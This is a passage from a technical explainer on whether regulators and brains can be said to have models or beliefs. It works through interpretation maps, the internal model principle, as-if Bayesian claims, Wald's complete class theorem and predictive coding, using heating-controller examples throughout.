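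The theorem establishes that this construction works for every regulator in the discrete, deterministic setting. Let R be a regulating set and G the good set. For each controller state c, let the belief B(c) be the set of environment states that occur with c in R. Let the goal N(c) be the set of environment states that occur with c in G. The proof has three parts:

1. **The beliefs are consistent.** Suppose the controller is in state c, and take any environment state in B(c). The pair belongs to R, and the system never leaves R, so the next pair also belongs to R. The next environment state is therefore in the belief assigned to the next controller state, as consistency requires. The argument also works backwards: if the beliefs are consistent, the system never leaves R.
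2. **Some belief is not empty.** R contains at least one pair, so at least one controller state has a possible environment state in its belief.
3. **The controller "believes" that its goal is met.** R lies inside G, so B(c) lies inside N(c) for every c. Again, the argument works in both directions.

An agent is therefore a good regulator with regulating set R if and only if an observer can consistently attribute these beliefs and goals to it. Virgo and colleagues say that the belief and goal maps are just R and G "in disguise". Since the two descriptions are equivalent, we learn nothing more about a regulator by finding that it has beliefs of this kind.

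In return, unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one covers every good regulator in its setting, including needlessly complex ones and those that cannot fully observe their surroundings. Even when an organism regulates only its own body, the beliefs attributed to it are about the environment.

The theorem uses the real environment as the model, but an observer may choose a simpler one. For the two-state controller, we could replace the temperatures with two hidden states, "low" and "high". Heating turns "low" into "high" and produces a "warm" reading, and resting does the reverse. It is consistent to attribute the belief "low" to the controller's "heat" state and "high" to its "rest" state. This model predicts every reading correctly as long as the controller alternates between the two states.

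*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) argues that an observer can interpret a brain's states and dynamics as if the brain had a generative model. That model need not copy the structure of the environment, and a more suitable standard is whether the model and the environment produce the same observations.

Because the beliefs contain no probabilities, the theorem does not provide a variational free energy. We can add probabilities to the interpretation in which the controller is certain of the temperature by giving 19 °C and 20 °C a probability of one in the corresponding controller states. Every reading in the cycle then has a surprisal of zero, and F is always zero. We can't add probabilities to the beliefs {18, 19} and {20, 21} in the same way, because after heating and a "cool" reading, Bayes' theorem gives 19 °C a probability of one, so the "heat" state cannot also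 assign some probability to 18 °C.

Normally distributed noise in the room would eventually push the temperature out of any fixed band, so no regulating set would exist and the controller would not be a good regulator by this definition. Virgo and colleagues say that it would be straightforward to allow several possible next states without assigning them probabilities, which could represent draughts of limited size, but they do not consider the extension to probabilistic systems obvious.

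### Doorstops and detectives

A doorstop has only one internal state and does its job by staying where it is. If it keeps the door in the good set, the theorem assigns it a belief that never changes. The reasoning attributed to the doorstop is roughly "the door is in one of these positions now, so it will be in one of them next". The set of positions may be complicated and the door may move within it, but the doorstop's state does not track this. Virgo and colleagues call the interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously.

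The definition of a regulator doesn't require the regulator to affect what it regulates, so even less useful objects qualify. If the surrounding earth keeps a cellar between 18 °C and 21 °C all year, a brick on the floor counts as a good regulator of the cellar's temperature.

At the other extreme, a detective searches for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's actions affect what they find, which in turn changes their internal states. Virgo and colleagues expect the beliefs that the theorem assigns to a detective to reflect what the detective actually knows about the case. The two-state controller is in between, because its belief follows the sensor but can take only two values.

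Because of this range, the theorem also covers the many simple robots and simulated creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, since the required model may be as trivial as the doorstop's. They suggest that interpretations become less trivial as an agent becomes more "intertwined" with its environment. They do not yet have a way to measure this, so the statement that every good regulator has a model does not distinguish brains from simple objects such as bricks.

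### The internal model principle

Control theorists have their own version of the claim, called the internal model principle. The usual summary is that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, but the explainer *The Internal Model Principle* says that "every word needs a footnote" in that sentence. Wonham (2018), one of the principle's originators, asks whether an internal model is necessary for perfect tracking.

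Integral control is the simplest example. Once the error is zero, the extra power that offsets the heat lost through an open window stays constant, as the heat loss does. If the outdoor temperature rises and falls every day, plain integral control leaves a small daily ripple in the room's temperature. To remove it completely, the controller needs a part that can produce a daily rhythm even when the error is zero.

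Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, identify four assumptions behind one well-known version of the principle:

1. The environment produces disturbances but nothing affects it, while the controller and the thing it regulates, such as a room, affect each other.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
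3. Once the system is on target, the controller's changes no longer depend on the state of the room.
4. On target, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the room and the controller.

The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including the controller itself. "Model" here means a simplified copy in which each state of the whole system corresponds to a controller state, and the two change in step. The fourth assumption, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate in practice, is needed to show that the controller models the environment alone. The third is also restrictive, because a controller that has to keep responding to noise to stay within a margin violates it.

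They then prove that every model of this kind yields an interpretation map. Suppose the outdoor temperature repeats exactly every 24 hours and a controller uses an internal clock to cancel its effect. When the clock reads six, the corresponding belief is the set of all environment states that occur at six. If the environment's state also includes whether the date is odd or even, the belief contains both possibilities. An hour later, the belief contains the states that occur at seven.

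This inference is very limited, because once the room is on target, observations never affect the beliefs, which change with the clock. The beliefs also never overlap, because each environment state corresponds to only one clock time. For the two-state heater, however, the largest regulating set gives overlapping beliefs, since both include 19 °C and 20 °C. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that interpretation maps are a more general notion of a model than the one in the internal model principle.

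### What the observer chooses

The 2025 paper by Virgo and colleagues lists three choices that an observer has to make before treating a system as a regulator with beliefs:

- which system is the agent, and where its boundary lies
- what the agent is trying to do, which determines the good set
- how it achieves this, which determines the regulating set

The two-state heater illustrates the last choice, since the regulating set determines whether the beliefs we attribute to it are certain or uncertain. The first choice matters just as much. We could treat the room as the agent and the controller as its environment, with only small changes to the mathematics. In the two-step cycle, the room would then "believe" that the controller is in "heat" whenever the room is at 19 °C, and in "rest" whenever the room is at 20 °C.

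Virgo and colleagues adopt a version of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals. They add that the choice of beliefs and goals is not arbitrary, because it depends on real patterns in the system's dynamics. For example, with the actual room as the model, no observer can consistently attribute the swapped beliefs to the heater.

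They also consider ways to remove the observer. One could study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set at once, or find a numerical measure that ranks them. One could also use biology to single out a goal, for instance by defining the good set as all the states in which the organism still exists. This would bring the theory closer to the free energy principle's concern with persistence, but a good set may still contain several regulating sets, each with its own beliefs.

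### The resemblance to the free energy principle

The 2025 theorem arose partly from an attempt to remove the approximations and technical assumptions from Friston's 2019 paper on "things" and find out what it really claims. The theorem's belief map resembles the paper's synchronisation map, and the arguments have a similar outline. The theorem derives beliefs from a set of states that the system never leaves, whereas Friston's paper derives them from a steady state. Virgo and colleagues say they do not know whether there is a precise relation between the two.

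The 2021 paper makes a more detailed, though tentative, comparison. It matches the machine with the internal states as they respond to the sensory states, the interpretation map with the function that assigns a belief q to each internal state, and the model with the likelihood that one can calculate from the steady-state density. The free energy principle therefore seems to have all the components of an interpretation, but Virgo and colleagues could not find the condition that relates them, which requires each belief to be an update of the previous one.

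The heating model shows why this condition matters. Suppose the room's temperature is fixed but unknown, with prior N(20, 1), and the sensor's errors are independent with variance 1. After one reading of 16 °C, the posterior is N(18, 1/2). After a second reading of 16 °C, the posterior should be about N(17.3, 1/3), because the second reading is further evidence that the room is cold. A belief that depends only on the present reading, as in the steady-state version of the free energy principle, would still be N(18, 1/2). That is the correct posterior given the second reading alone, but it is not the correct update because it ignores the first reading.

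The beliefs become consistent if we model the room's temperature as drawn afresh from N(20, 1) before every reading. Earlier readings are then irrelevant, and N(18, 1/2) is correct each time. Under this model, a noise-free circuit that stores the midpoint between 20 °C and the latest reading passes the test exactly. But the model is false, because real rooms change temperature gradually.

Interpretation maps permit such a model because they require it to be consistent but not necessarily true. In the free energy principle, by contrast, the model comes from the actual dynamics of the system and its surroundings. The 2021 paper suggests that the best of the many models an observer could use may be the one that most closely matches the real environment, and that this might be an important idea behind the principle.

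## What an as-if claim commits its user to

To say that a system behaves as if it were Bayesian is to compare what it does with what an ideal reasoner would do in its place. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes the general method, which is to take a formal theory of rationality, fill in its parameters, such as a prior and a goal, and check whether the system's effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that the theory prescribes. This comparison can fail, even though it leaves open how the system works.

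An as-if claim covers a range of inputs, including some that never occurred. The heating circuit may match the Bayesian rule at every reading between 15 °C and 21 °C but not at 30 °C, because the heater is already off and its power can't fall any further. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. No finite record of the system's behaviour can establish this.

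The time scale matters too. Many heaters are either fully on or fully off, and produce half power by staying on half the time. Averaged over ten minutes, such a heater's output may match a rule that varies the power smoothly, but it doesn't match from one second to the next.

The match also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) points out that claims of optimal perception concern only the stage that interprets signals from the senses. The awkward position of the eye's light receptors at the back of the retina doesn't count against such a claim, though it would count against a claim that the eye and brain together are optimal. Finally, the observer has to name a goal. A controller that lets a house cool to 12 °C overnight does badly if the goal is comfort and well if the goal is saving fuel.

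Someone who makes an as-if claim does not assert that the system stores probabilities, computes gradients or represents anything. A table that lists a response for each input would fit the claim just as well. McGregor and colleagues point out that someone can believe a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Their framework can't distinguish these beliefs, because both describe the same state of the world. For the same reason, it does little to explain the delays and mistakes of someone who has to work out the square.

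### Billiard players and leaves

The economist Milton Friedman made as-if claims famous in a 1953 essay on economic method. He wrote that expert billiard players make their shots as if they knew the mathematical formulas for the best directions and could calculate with them very quickly. Nobody thinks they do, but we trust the hypothesis because players who couldn't reach much the same results would not be experts.

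The free energy principle appeals to survival in the same way. Systems that let surprisal rise too far do not last, so those we find must be keeping it low. Such arguments support a conclusion about results under conditions like those in which the selection took place. A billiards player who became an expert on level tables may miss on a sloping one, where the right formulas would still give the right shot.

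For Friedman, a hypothesis includes a list of the circumstances in which its formula works. For example, a compact ball dropped from a roof falls as if it were in a vacuum, but a feather does not.

In another of Friedman's examples, a tree's leaves are arranged as if each one sought as much sunlight as possible and could move instantly to a better spot. An alternative hypothesis is that leaves simply grow more densely where there is more sun. Friedman preferred this one because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests, not because its assumptions are more realistic. But if we know the mechanism, we can predict where the as-if hypothesis will fail. For example, it wrongly implies that a potted tree's leaves would rearrange themselves as soon as someone turned the tree around.

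Scholars still dispute how far Friedman meant to go. In *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, Hoyningen-Huene (2017) argues that economists have seriously misread the essay and that several of its statements, taken together, fit none of the usual readings.

### Dennett's stance and real patterns

Daniel Dennett applied similar reasoning to minds. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what a rational agent in the system's place ought to believe and want, and predicts that the system will act accordingly. The physical stance instead predicts behaviour from physical make-up. Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, but Dennett held that for some systems it is much more productive than the physical stance.

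Dennett connected this to compression in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a full list, even after we add any exceptions. By this standard, "she wants to catch the 8:15 train" captures a real pattern if it lets us leave out a vast amount of detail about muscles and nerves. "It wants the room at 20 °C" also works for a heating circuit, but it lets us leave out much less, since the circuit's wiring is simple enough to describe directly.

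### Every system is optimal for something

McGregor and colleagues wanted a mathematical counterpart to the intentional stance. In their framework, a system produces an action and receives a sensor value at each time step. Its policy gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and sensor values. An observer imagines an environment that responds to the actions and occasionally produces a success, which the system cannot see.

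The system's supposed goal is to make at least one success as likely as possible. If no other policy would give a higher chance of success in the environment the observer imagines, the observer may attribute to the system the belief that it is in that environment and the goal of succeeding there. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one.

Every system qualifies for at least one such attribution. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), defines a "doom" environment in which success never occurs. Every policy has zero chance of success there, so every policy is optimal. An observer may therefore describe a brick, a heater or a person as an ideal agent in that environment.

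One could try to avoid this by requiring the system's policy to be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues proved that a policy meets this requirement for some environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random.

Every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy in some environment. A two-state heater, for example, heats after a "cool" reading and rests after a "warm" one. Its environment could give random readings and a 75% chance of success at every step, but make success permanently impossible after any departure from this behaviour. The heater never departs from it, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy might depart from it before its first success and then never succeed. An environment built in the same way around a faulty heater, which heats after "warm" and rests after "cool", would make the faulty heater's policy the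 only optimal one.

A policy that chooses at random can't be the only optimal one. It is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do at least as well.

So we cannot identify agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. McGregor and colleagues suspect that it will rarely if ever help to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that acting any other way would mean failure. But their framework has no way to rank attributions, which they call a crucial missing component.

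### Beliefs that assume failure so far

The beliefs attributed to a system should also make sense over time. McGregor and colleagues proved that if a policy is optimal for an environment, then what remains of the policy after some actions and readings is optimal for an updated environment. The update, which they call value-laden filtering, resembles using Bayes' theorem to take the actions and readings into account. But it also assumes that no success has occurred yet, even though the system can't tell and the assumption may be false.

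The following example has the same structure as their more abstract one. You need to get a message to a friend at least once. You leave it on the answering machine at your friend's home. There is a 90% chance that your friend is home and hears it; otherwise your friend is at the office. You have time for one more call, which will get through if you call the right place.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that your friend is at home and a 10% chance that they are at the office. If your first call is to their home, your second should be to the office. Calling home again would leave the overall chance of reaching them at 90%, while calling the office would raise it to 100%. The second call matters only if the first fails, and in that case your friend is at the office. Value-laden filtering therefore assigns you the belief that your friend is certainly at the office, although you still think they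 are probably at home and only act as if you held that belief.

An observer can restore the ordinary belief by changing the goal. Suppose only the first success counts. You can then believe there is a 90% probability that your friend is at home and still call the office, because there is nothing left to gain by calling home. McGregor and colleagues show that such a change is always possible, and that ordinary Bayesian updating then works. So the same phone call fits two different beliefs, each paired with a different goal.

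With limited memory, the updating can fail altogether. Suppose a driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember having passed any. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half, and this random policy is the only optimal one for a driver without memory. After the first exit, the updated problem is to leave at the next exit, and a driver who believed that would leave for certain instead of tossing a coin. We can therefore attribute the right problem to the driver at the start of the journey, but not beliefs that update properly along the way.

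### When good decision rules are Bayesian

The doom reading is empty because the observer can choose both the environment and the goal. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, covers the case where the losses and the reliability of the evidence are fixed and only the prior is free to vary.

Suppose a controller decides each evening whether to heat a pipe overnight. Leaving the heating off on a freezing night costs €900 on average, and heating on a mild night wastes €100. The right choice costs nothing. A sensor registers "cold" before 80% of freezing nights and 20% of mild ones. There are four rules that do not choose at random:

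| Rule | Average loss on freezing nights | Average loss on mild nights |
|---|---|---|
| Always heat | €0 | €100 |
| Never heat | €900 | €0 |
| Heat after "cold" | €180 | €20 |
| Heat after "warm" | €720 | €80 |

One rule dominates another if its average loss is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A rule is admissible if no rule dominates it. Heating after "warm" is not admissible, because heating after "cold" dominates it, but the other three rules are. A rule is Bayes for a given prior if it has the lowest average loss when we weight the states by that prior.

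With finitely many states, observations and actions, every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior. In the example, heating only after "cold" is Bayes if the prior probability of a freezing night is between about 3% and 31%. Above that range the best rule is to always heat, and below it the best rule is to never heat.

The proof is geometric. We plot each rule, including rules that choose at random between others, as a point whose coordinates are its average losses in the two states. The points fill a region without dents. Since nothing in the region beats an admissible rule in both states, we can draw a straight line through that rule's point with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, and these weights, scaled to add up to one, are the prior.

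Outside the finite case, the theorem needs further conditions, which *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) describes as strong assumptions of compactness and continuity. Roughly, these rule out sudden jumps in the losses and problems with ever better solutions that approach a limit without reaching it. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) explains that they make it possible to approximate the problem by a finite game. Lucien Le Cam later weakened the conditions.

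Without such conditions, an admissible rule may not be Bayes for any prior. Suppose a room could have any temperature, the sensor has normally distributed errors, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. Using the reading as the estimate is admissible, but no prior makes the reading the best estimate. Under a prior N(20, v), for example, the best estimate lies closer to 20 °C than the reading does. The reading is only the limit of these Bayes estimates as v grows. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) reviews Wald's results on limits of this kind.

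The converse can also fail. A Bayes rule may be inadmissible if its prior gives some state zero probability, because its losses in that state then do not affect its expected loss under that prior.

Even where the theorem applies, it concerns only the rule. A relay that switches the heating on when a needle drops below a mark can implement "heat after cold". For this rule, the theorem provides a range of priors under which the relay's choices are optimal, but the relay need not contain any of them.

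### The same decisions from different priors

So far the losses were fixed. If an observer can choose them too, the prior is no longer even confined to a range. Write π(x) for the prior probability of state x and L(x, a) for the loss from action a in that state. Multiply the losses in each state by any positive number c(x), and divide the prior probability of that state by the same number:

[π(x)/c(x)] × [c(x) L(x, a)] = π(x) L(x, a)

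The product of prior and loss stays the same in each state, so the sum over all states does too. The new prior may no longer add up to one, but rescaling it multiplies every action's expected loss by the same amount, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. Observations don't distinguish the two versions either, because the likelihood multiplies both equally.

Suppose one controller gives a freezing night a prior probability of 10% and has the losses above, €900 for a mistake on a freezing night and €100 for a mistake on any other night. A second controller has the freezing-night losses divided by nine, so either mistake costs €100, and its prior is raised to 50% to compensate. After a "cold" reading, the first controller's probability of frost is 31% and the second's is 80%, but the two make the same decision whatever the reading.

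Offering the controllers bets on the weather would not settle which description is right, because the value of the winnings can be rescaled in the same way. A euro might matter more on a freezing night. To separate prior from loss, the observer has to assume that a euro's value doesn't depend on the weather, or find evidence beyond the system's choices.

Researchers on active inference sometimes cite Wald's theorem when they fold costs into priors. But the theorem takes the losses as fixed and pairs them with a prior. Rescaling the losses and the prior together can shift the relative importance of states from the losses to the prior, but it can't remove the losses entirely, because if every loss were zero, every action would be equally good.

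### Bayesian models of the mind

Psychologists have met the same problem with real data. Bowers and Davis argue that researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and aims until almost any behaviour looks optimal. One of their examples is football goalkeepers, who save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball is going but nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli and colleagues explained this by proposing a different aim, to feel less bad about conceding, because a goalkeeper who stood still might feel worse than one who had visibly tried. That is plausible, but Bowers and Davis point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called them optimal at saving penalties.

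Another example is speed perception. Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. Weiss and colleagues explained this by a prior that favours slow movement and has more influence when the visual evidence is poor. They acknowledged having no direct evidence for the prior. Later experiments found that low contrast can make fast objects seem faster, and defenders of the model replied that such results could fit a prior that rises again at high speeds.

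In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) argue that few Bayesian modellers think people compute optimal solutions. The calculations would be intractable for most realistic problems, such as recognising smells from about 1,000 kinds of receptor. They compare a Bayesian model to the aerodynamics of bird flight, which constrains what a wing must achieve but doesn't describe its muscles and bones. On this view, optimality helps explain why people behave as they do, but not how their minds produce that behaviour.

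Explaining a behaviour by its optimality requires more than an as-if claim, because the behaviour might match the optimal solution by coincidence. Evolution or learning must also have favoured the behaviour because of what it achieves.

On flexibility, Griffiths and colleagues distinguish the Bayesian framework from the models that people build with it. A particular model can fail, but nobody can falsify the framework directly, which is also true of the germ theory of disease. They add that neural networks and other models also have many adjustable parts, and that Bayesian modellers at least have to state their assumptions openly.

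Their best example is a 2006 study by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, in which people predicted quantities such as a man's life span from his current age. The researchers took the priors from real-world statistics and derived the model's predictions from them. Choosing a new prior to repair a bad fit would have defeated the purpose of the study.

In their rejoinder *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) accept that all models have free parameters and that a framework should be judged by how productive it is. However, they think a good fit is weak evidence for any particular prior, since another prior and likelihood may well fit equally closely. They say a Bayesian model would make an important contribution if it predicted something new that other models missed, but that this rarely happens. They also quote researchers who seem to claim that brains really perform or approximate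 Bayesian computations. They suspect the work would have caused much less excitement if those researchers had meant only the weaker, as-if claim.

The study of life spans shows that an as-if Bayesian model can make predictions that could prove wrong. This does not support the explanation of the goalkeepers, whose supposed goal was chosen after the data were known, and success on one task does not show that people are close to optimal in general. A later critique, *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, uses a series of case studies to argue that the choice of tasks and the choice of models both undermine the Bayesian case. If researchers report mainly the tasks on which people do well, or pick different assumptions for each task, a collection of good fits may reflect those choices more than how the mind works.

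### What makes an as-if claim informative

How much an as-if claim rules out depends on what the observer fixes in advance, as the pipe controller shows. Suppose its sensor now gives 100 different readings, and colder readings are always stronger evidence of frost. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible rules for which readings turn the heating on. If the observer may choose any environment and goal, every rule is optimal for some choice of the two. If the losses and the sensor's reliability are fixed and only the prior is free, then, ties aside, a Bayesian controller must heat at every reading up to some cut-off and at none above it. Only 101 rules have this form, including "always" and "never", so the claim that the controller is as-if Bayesian now rules out almost all of the possible rules.

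The Bayesian description is also short. Listing what the controller does at each reading takes 100 bits, while giving the cut-off takes about seven. Dennett counts a pattern as real when it allows this kind of saving. But "it heats at the 37 coldest readings" is just as short and mentions no beliefs or goals. On the original readings, brevity therefore favours a rule with a cut-off, but not the Bayesian description of that rule.

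The two descriptions make different predictions when something else changes. Suppose that the controller with the sensor that registers only "cold" or "warm" also receives the price of heating. So far it has heated after "cold" and not after "warm", which is compatible with any prior probability of frost between 3% and 31%. If the observer sets the prior at 10%, the share of nights with frost in weather records, the Bayesian description predicts that the controller will stop heating after "cold" once the cost of wasted heating rises above €400, a situation it has never faced. A simple relay would keep heating after "cold" at any price.

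If the controller still heats after "cold" when waste costs €700, the prediction has failed. The observer could keep the Bayesian description by raising the prior to 20%, which also fits all the earlier evenings. But the observer would then have to give up the weather records that made the prediction possible.

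## What a literal mechanism of free energy minimisation would be

An observer can test whether a controller responds to prices as a Bayesian would without opening its case. The literal reading is a claim about what is inside the case: parts of the system encode q or the slopes of F, and these parts cause its behaviour. For this to be true, the system has to meet three conditions:

1. Identifiable parts carry the parameters of q, such as its mean, and change when q should change.
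2. Identifiable parts carry the slopes of F, or the prediction errors that make up those slopes.
3. Changing any of these parts directly alters the system's behaviour as the equations imply.

No part of the system has to represent the value of F, just as a ball can roll downhill without measuring its height. The generative model doesn't need separate storage either, because the strengths of the connections between parts can embody its variances.

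### Two controllers with the same output

The plain heating circuit turns the reading y directly into a change in the heater's power a:

da/dt = (20 − y)/2

A second controller has a component that stores an estimate m of the room's temperature. Two more components compute the errors 20 − m and y − m. Both errors move the estimate, and the second error also adjusts the heater:

dm/dt = (20 − m) + (y − m)

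da/dt = −(y − m)

The right-hand sides are the slopes of F for the heating model with both variances equal to 1, with the signs reversed so that F decreases. If the estimate moves much faster than the power, then at a reading of 16 °C the estimate settles at 18 °C and the power rises by 2 units per minute. The plain circuit raises the power at the same rate, so an observer watching only the heaters would see no difference.

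An engineer who interfered with the parts would see one. The table shows what the second controller does while someone holds the reading at 16 °C:

| Intervention | Estimate settles at | Rise in power per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 °C | 2 |
| Hold the estimate at 20 °C | 20 °C | 4 |
| Stop the error 20 − m from moving the estimate | 16 °C | 0 |
| Stop the error y − m from moving the estimate | 20 °C | 4 |

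In the third row, removing the pull towards 20 °C has the most surprising effect. The estimate drifts to the reading, so the remaining error disappears and the heater stops responding to the cold. The plain circuit lacks the parts that these interventions would change.

Recording from a controller's parts would not be enough to show that it has this mechanism. A third controller might run its heater with the plain circuit while a separate chip computes m and both errors and shows them on a display. Probing the chip would reveal an accurate record of the posterior mean, but changing that record would not affect the heater. This controller meets the first two conditions but fails the third.

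An electrician might still call m a filtered reading and see no need to mention beliefs. The second controller meets the conditions, but only minimally, because the variance of its q is fixed and so the mean is all it has to encode. A richer device would also store its uncertainty and rely less on the sensor when the sensor became noisier.

### Having a model

Seth and colleagues, discussing the steam-engine governor, distinguished being a model from having one. In their terms, the plain circuit can at most be a model of its surroundings, whereas the second controller has one. They suggest that having a model may matter for imagination, thinking about what might have happened, voluntary action and perhaps the difference between conscious and unconscious perception. A stored model can be useful before there are any relevant observations. For instance, a controller with a model of how fast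 the house cools could work out at midnight when to start heating so that the bedroom is at 20 °C by seven.

The second controller passes their test of new predictions, since the hypothesis that it stores an estimate leads to the predictions in the table above. But this test is easier to pass than the three conditions. The as-if description of the pipe controller also led to a new prediction, about how the controller would respond to a higher price, without any claim about its parts. To support a literal reading, the new predictions must be about what happens when someone measures or changes the parts.

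Seth and colleagues also think that researchers can move gradually from a useful description towards claims about causes by adding detail. However, adding detail doesn't by itself make a description more literal. For example, one could keep adding variances to the model of the plain circuit without finding any of them in the wiring.

### How descent on F becomes predictive coding

Predictive coding is the most developed proposal for how a brain might meet the three conditions. It follows from descent on F if the distributions in the generative model are normal (Gaussian) and q is a spike at a single estimate. The negative logarithm of a normal density is the squared difference from the mean divided by twice the variance, plus a constant, so its slope is the difference divided by the variance. Each normal distribution therefore contributes one prediction error, weighted by its precision (the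 inverse of the variance).

In general, an observation need not be in the same units as the hidden state. Suppose the sensor produces a voltage, and g(x) is the voltage expected at room temperature x. The rule for the estimate, in the form that Kataoka and Doya summarise, becomes:

dm/dt = (20 − m)/v1 + g′(m) · (y − g(m))/v2

Here g(m) is the predicted voltage, y − g(m) is the error in that prediction, and g′(m) is the slope of g, which converts the error into a correction to the temperature estimate. If the sensor gives 0.1 volts per degree, an estimate of 18 °C predicts 1.8 volts. A reading of 1.6 volts gives an error of −0.2 volts, which pushes the estimate down.

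The fixed 20 can also be replaced by a prediction. If the room is usually at 20 °C when people are at home and 14 °C when they are away, a higher level can estimate whether anyone is at home and send down the temperature to expect. The error at the lower level goes back up and corrects that estimate. Kataoka and Doya assume a chain of this kind, in which each level of hidden states depends only on the level above. Each estimate then needs signals only from neighbouring levels, which makes the scheme attractive as a theory of the brain, because a neuron has access only to the signals that reach it.

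Other distributions lead to other signals. Suppose the sensor's errors follow a Laplace distribution, which makes extreme errors more likely than a normal distribution does. The negative logarithm of the Laplace distribution grows in proportion to the size of the error, so its slope is equally steep for errors of 1 °C and 10 °C. A component that followed this slope would register whether the reading was too high or too low, but not by how much. A system can therefore descend F without exchanging errors of the usual kind. Kataoka and Doya say that people often mistakenly treat the free energy principle and predictive coding as identical.

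The normal distributions also cause a biological problem, because errors and estimates can be negative but firing rates can't. If a modeller replaces negative rates with zero, the network no longer follows the slope of F in that range. Kataoka and Doya avoid this by allowing the prior and q to come from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal and Poisson distributions. If the likelihood stays normal and one ignores the skewness of q, descent on F still takes the form of predictive coding. Their model neurons can have non-negative firing rates and differently shaped responses to input. This mathematical result removes an objection to predictive coding, but it provides no evidence that real neurons work this way.

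### Which parts are hypotheses about neurons

The equations don't require separate cells for errors. In the second controller, the two errors that move the estimate add up to 20 + y − 2m. A single leaky component that received the set point and the reading as inputs would produce the same estimates without computing either error separately (though the heater would still need the difference y − m). If neuroscientists found no error cells in the cortex, that would be strong evidence against standard predictive coding, but brains might still descend F in some other way.

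Friston and Parr (2026) set out a recent version of the neural hypothesis in *The phantastic organ*. In this version, pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons of the cortex) in the upper layers send prediction errors to higher areas, and those in the deep layers send predictions to lower areas. The mathematician David Mumford proposed this arrangement in the early 1990s, and Friston and Parr still call the assignment of cells "speculative".

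They propose that precision works like a volume control on the cells that carry errors. The chemical messenger noradrenaline may set the precision of priors, acetylcholine that of sensory signals, and dopamine that of choices between actions. For movement, the brain sends down a prediction of what the stretch receptors in a muscle should signal. Reflexes in the spinal cord or brainstem, which have the same role as the heater, then adjust the muscle until the signal matches the prediction.

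The hypotheses can fail separately. For example, dopamine might have nothing to do with precision even if the upper layers do carry errors. Adding precision also makes the theory more flexible, because the signal an error cell sends is the error multiplied by its precision. An error of 2 with a precision of 1 gives a signal of 2, while an error of 1 with a precision of 4 gives a signal of 4. The better-predicted stimulus can therefore produce the larger response. Unless researchers fix or measure the precision independently, they can fit the theory to either result.

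### Evidence from brains

The simplest prediction of predictive coding is that unexpected stimuli produce larger responses than expected ones. If someone hears a low tone over and over and then a high one, the high tone typically evokes a larger response. But the neurons that respond to the low tone may be fatigued. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can alternate the tones until the listener expects alternation, then repeat one. The repeated tone is unexpected, so predictive coding implies a larger response, while fatigue implies a smaller one.

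Few findings clearly separate predictive processing from other theories. Walsh (2020), in a review of recordings from humans and other animals, describes its central hypothesis as the claim that one class of neurons represents predictions and another represents deviations from them. Walsh notes that predictive processing theories became influential while critics complained of too little evidence, partly because the theories' unique predictions are hard to test. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, tries to separate the principle's distinctive predictions from those it shares with older ideas, such as the hypothesis that brains perform Bayesian inference. The distinction matters because evidence that people combine prior knowledge with sensory data supports many theories, including some without neurons that represent prediction errors.

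Critics make the same complaint about active inference. *Prediction in action*, a review that aims to strengthen the empirical basis for active inference, acknowledges that they find it hard to derive distinct, falsifiable predictions from the framework.

Friston and Parr are more confident. They list findings that predictive coding explains, including that connections running up the cortex begin and end in different layers from those running down, and carry signals at different frequencies. The connections are weak evidence, because Mumford's hypothesis was meant to explain what those two-way pathways do, and facts a theory was meant to explain don't count as its successful predictions. The frequencies are more useful, since Friston and Parr derive the difference from the way errors and predictions combine. Both findings bear on predictive coding as a process theory, but showing that errors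 cause an animal's behaviour would require an intervention.

### Cultured neurons that separate mixed signals

Neurons in a dish are easier to control than a brain. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) grew cortical neurons from rat embryos on a grid of 64 electrodes. A computer switched two hidden sources on and off at random, and 32 of the electrodes delivered pulses that depended on both. Half of the 32 copied source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25% probability, and the other half did the reverse. If only source 1 was on, about 12 of the first 16 electrodes and about 4 of the other 16 delivered a pulse. To identify the sources, the neurons had to separate the mixture, much as a listener separates two voices at a party.

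Each culture went through 100 sessions. In every session it received the same sequence of 256 patterns, one per second, and then rested for about four minutes. In 30 experiments without drugs, some groups of neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many neurons need to change their connections, reduced this specialisation.

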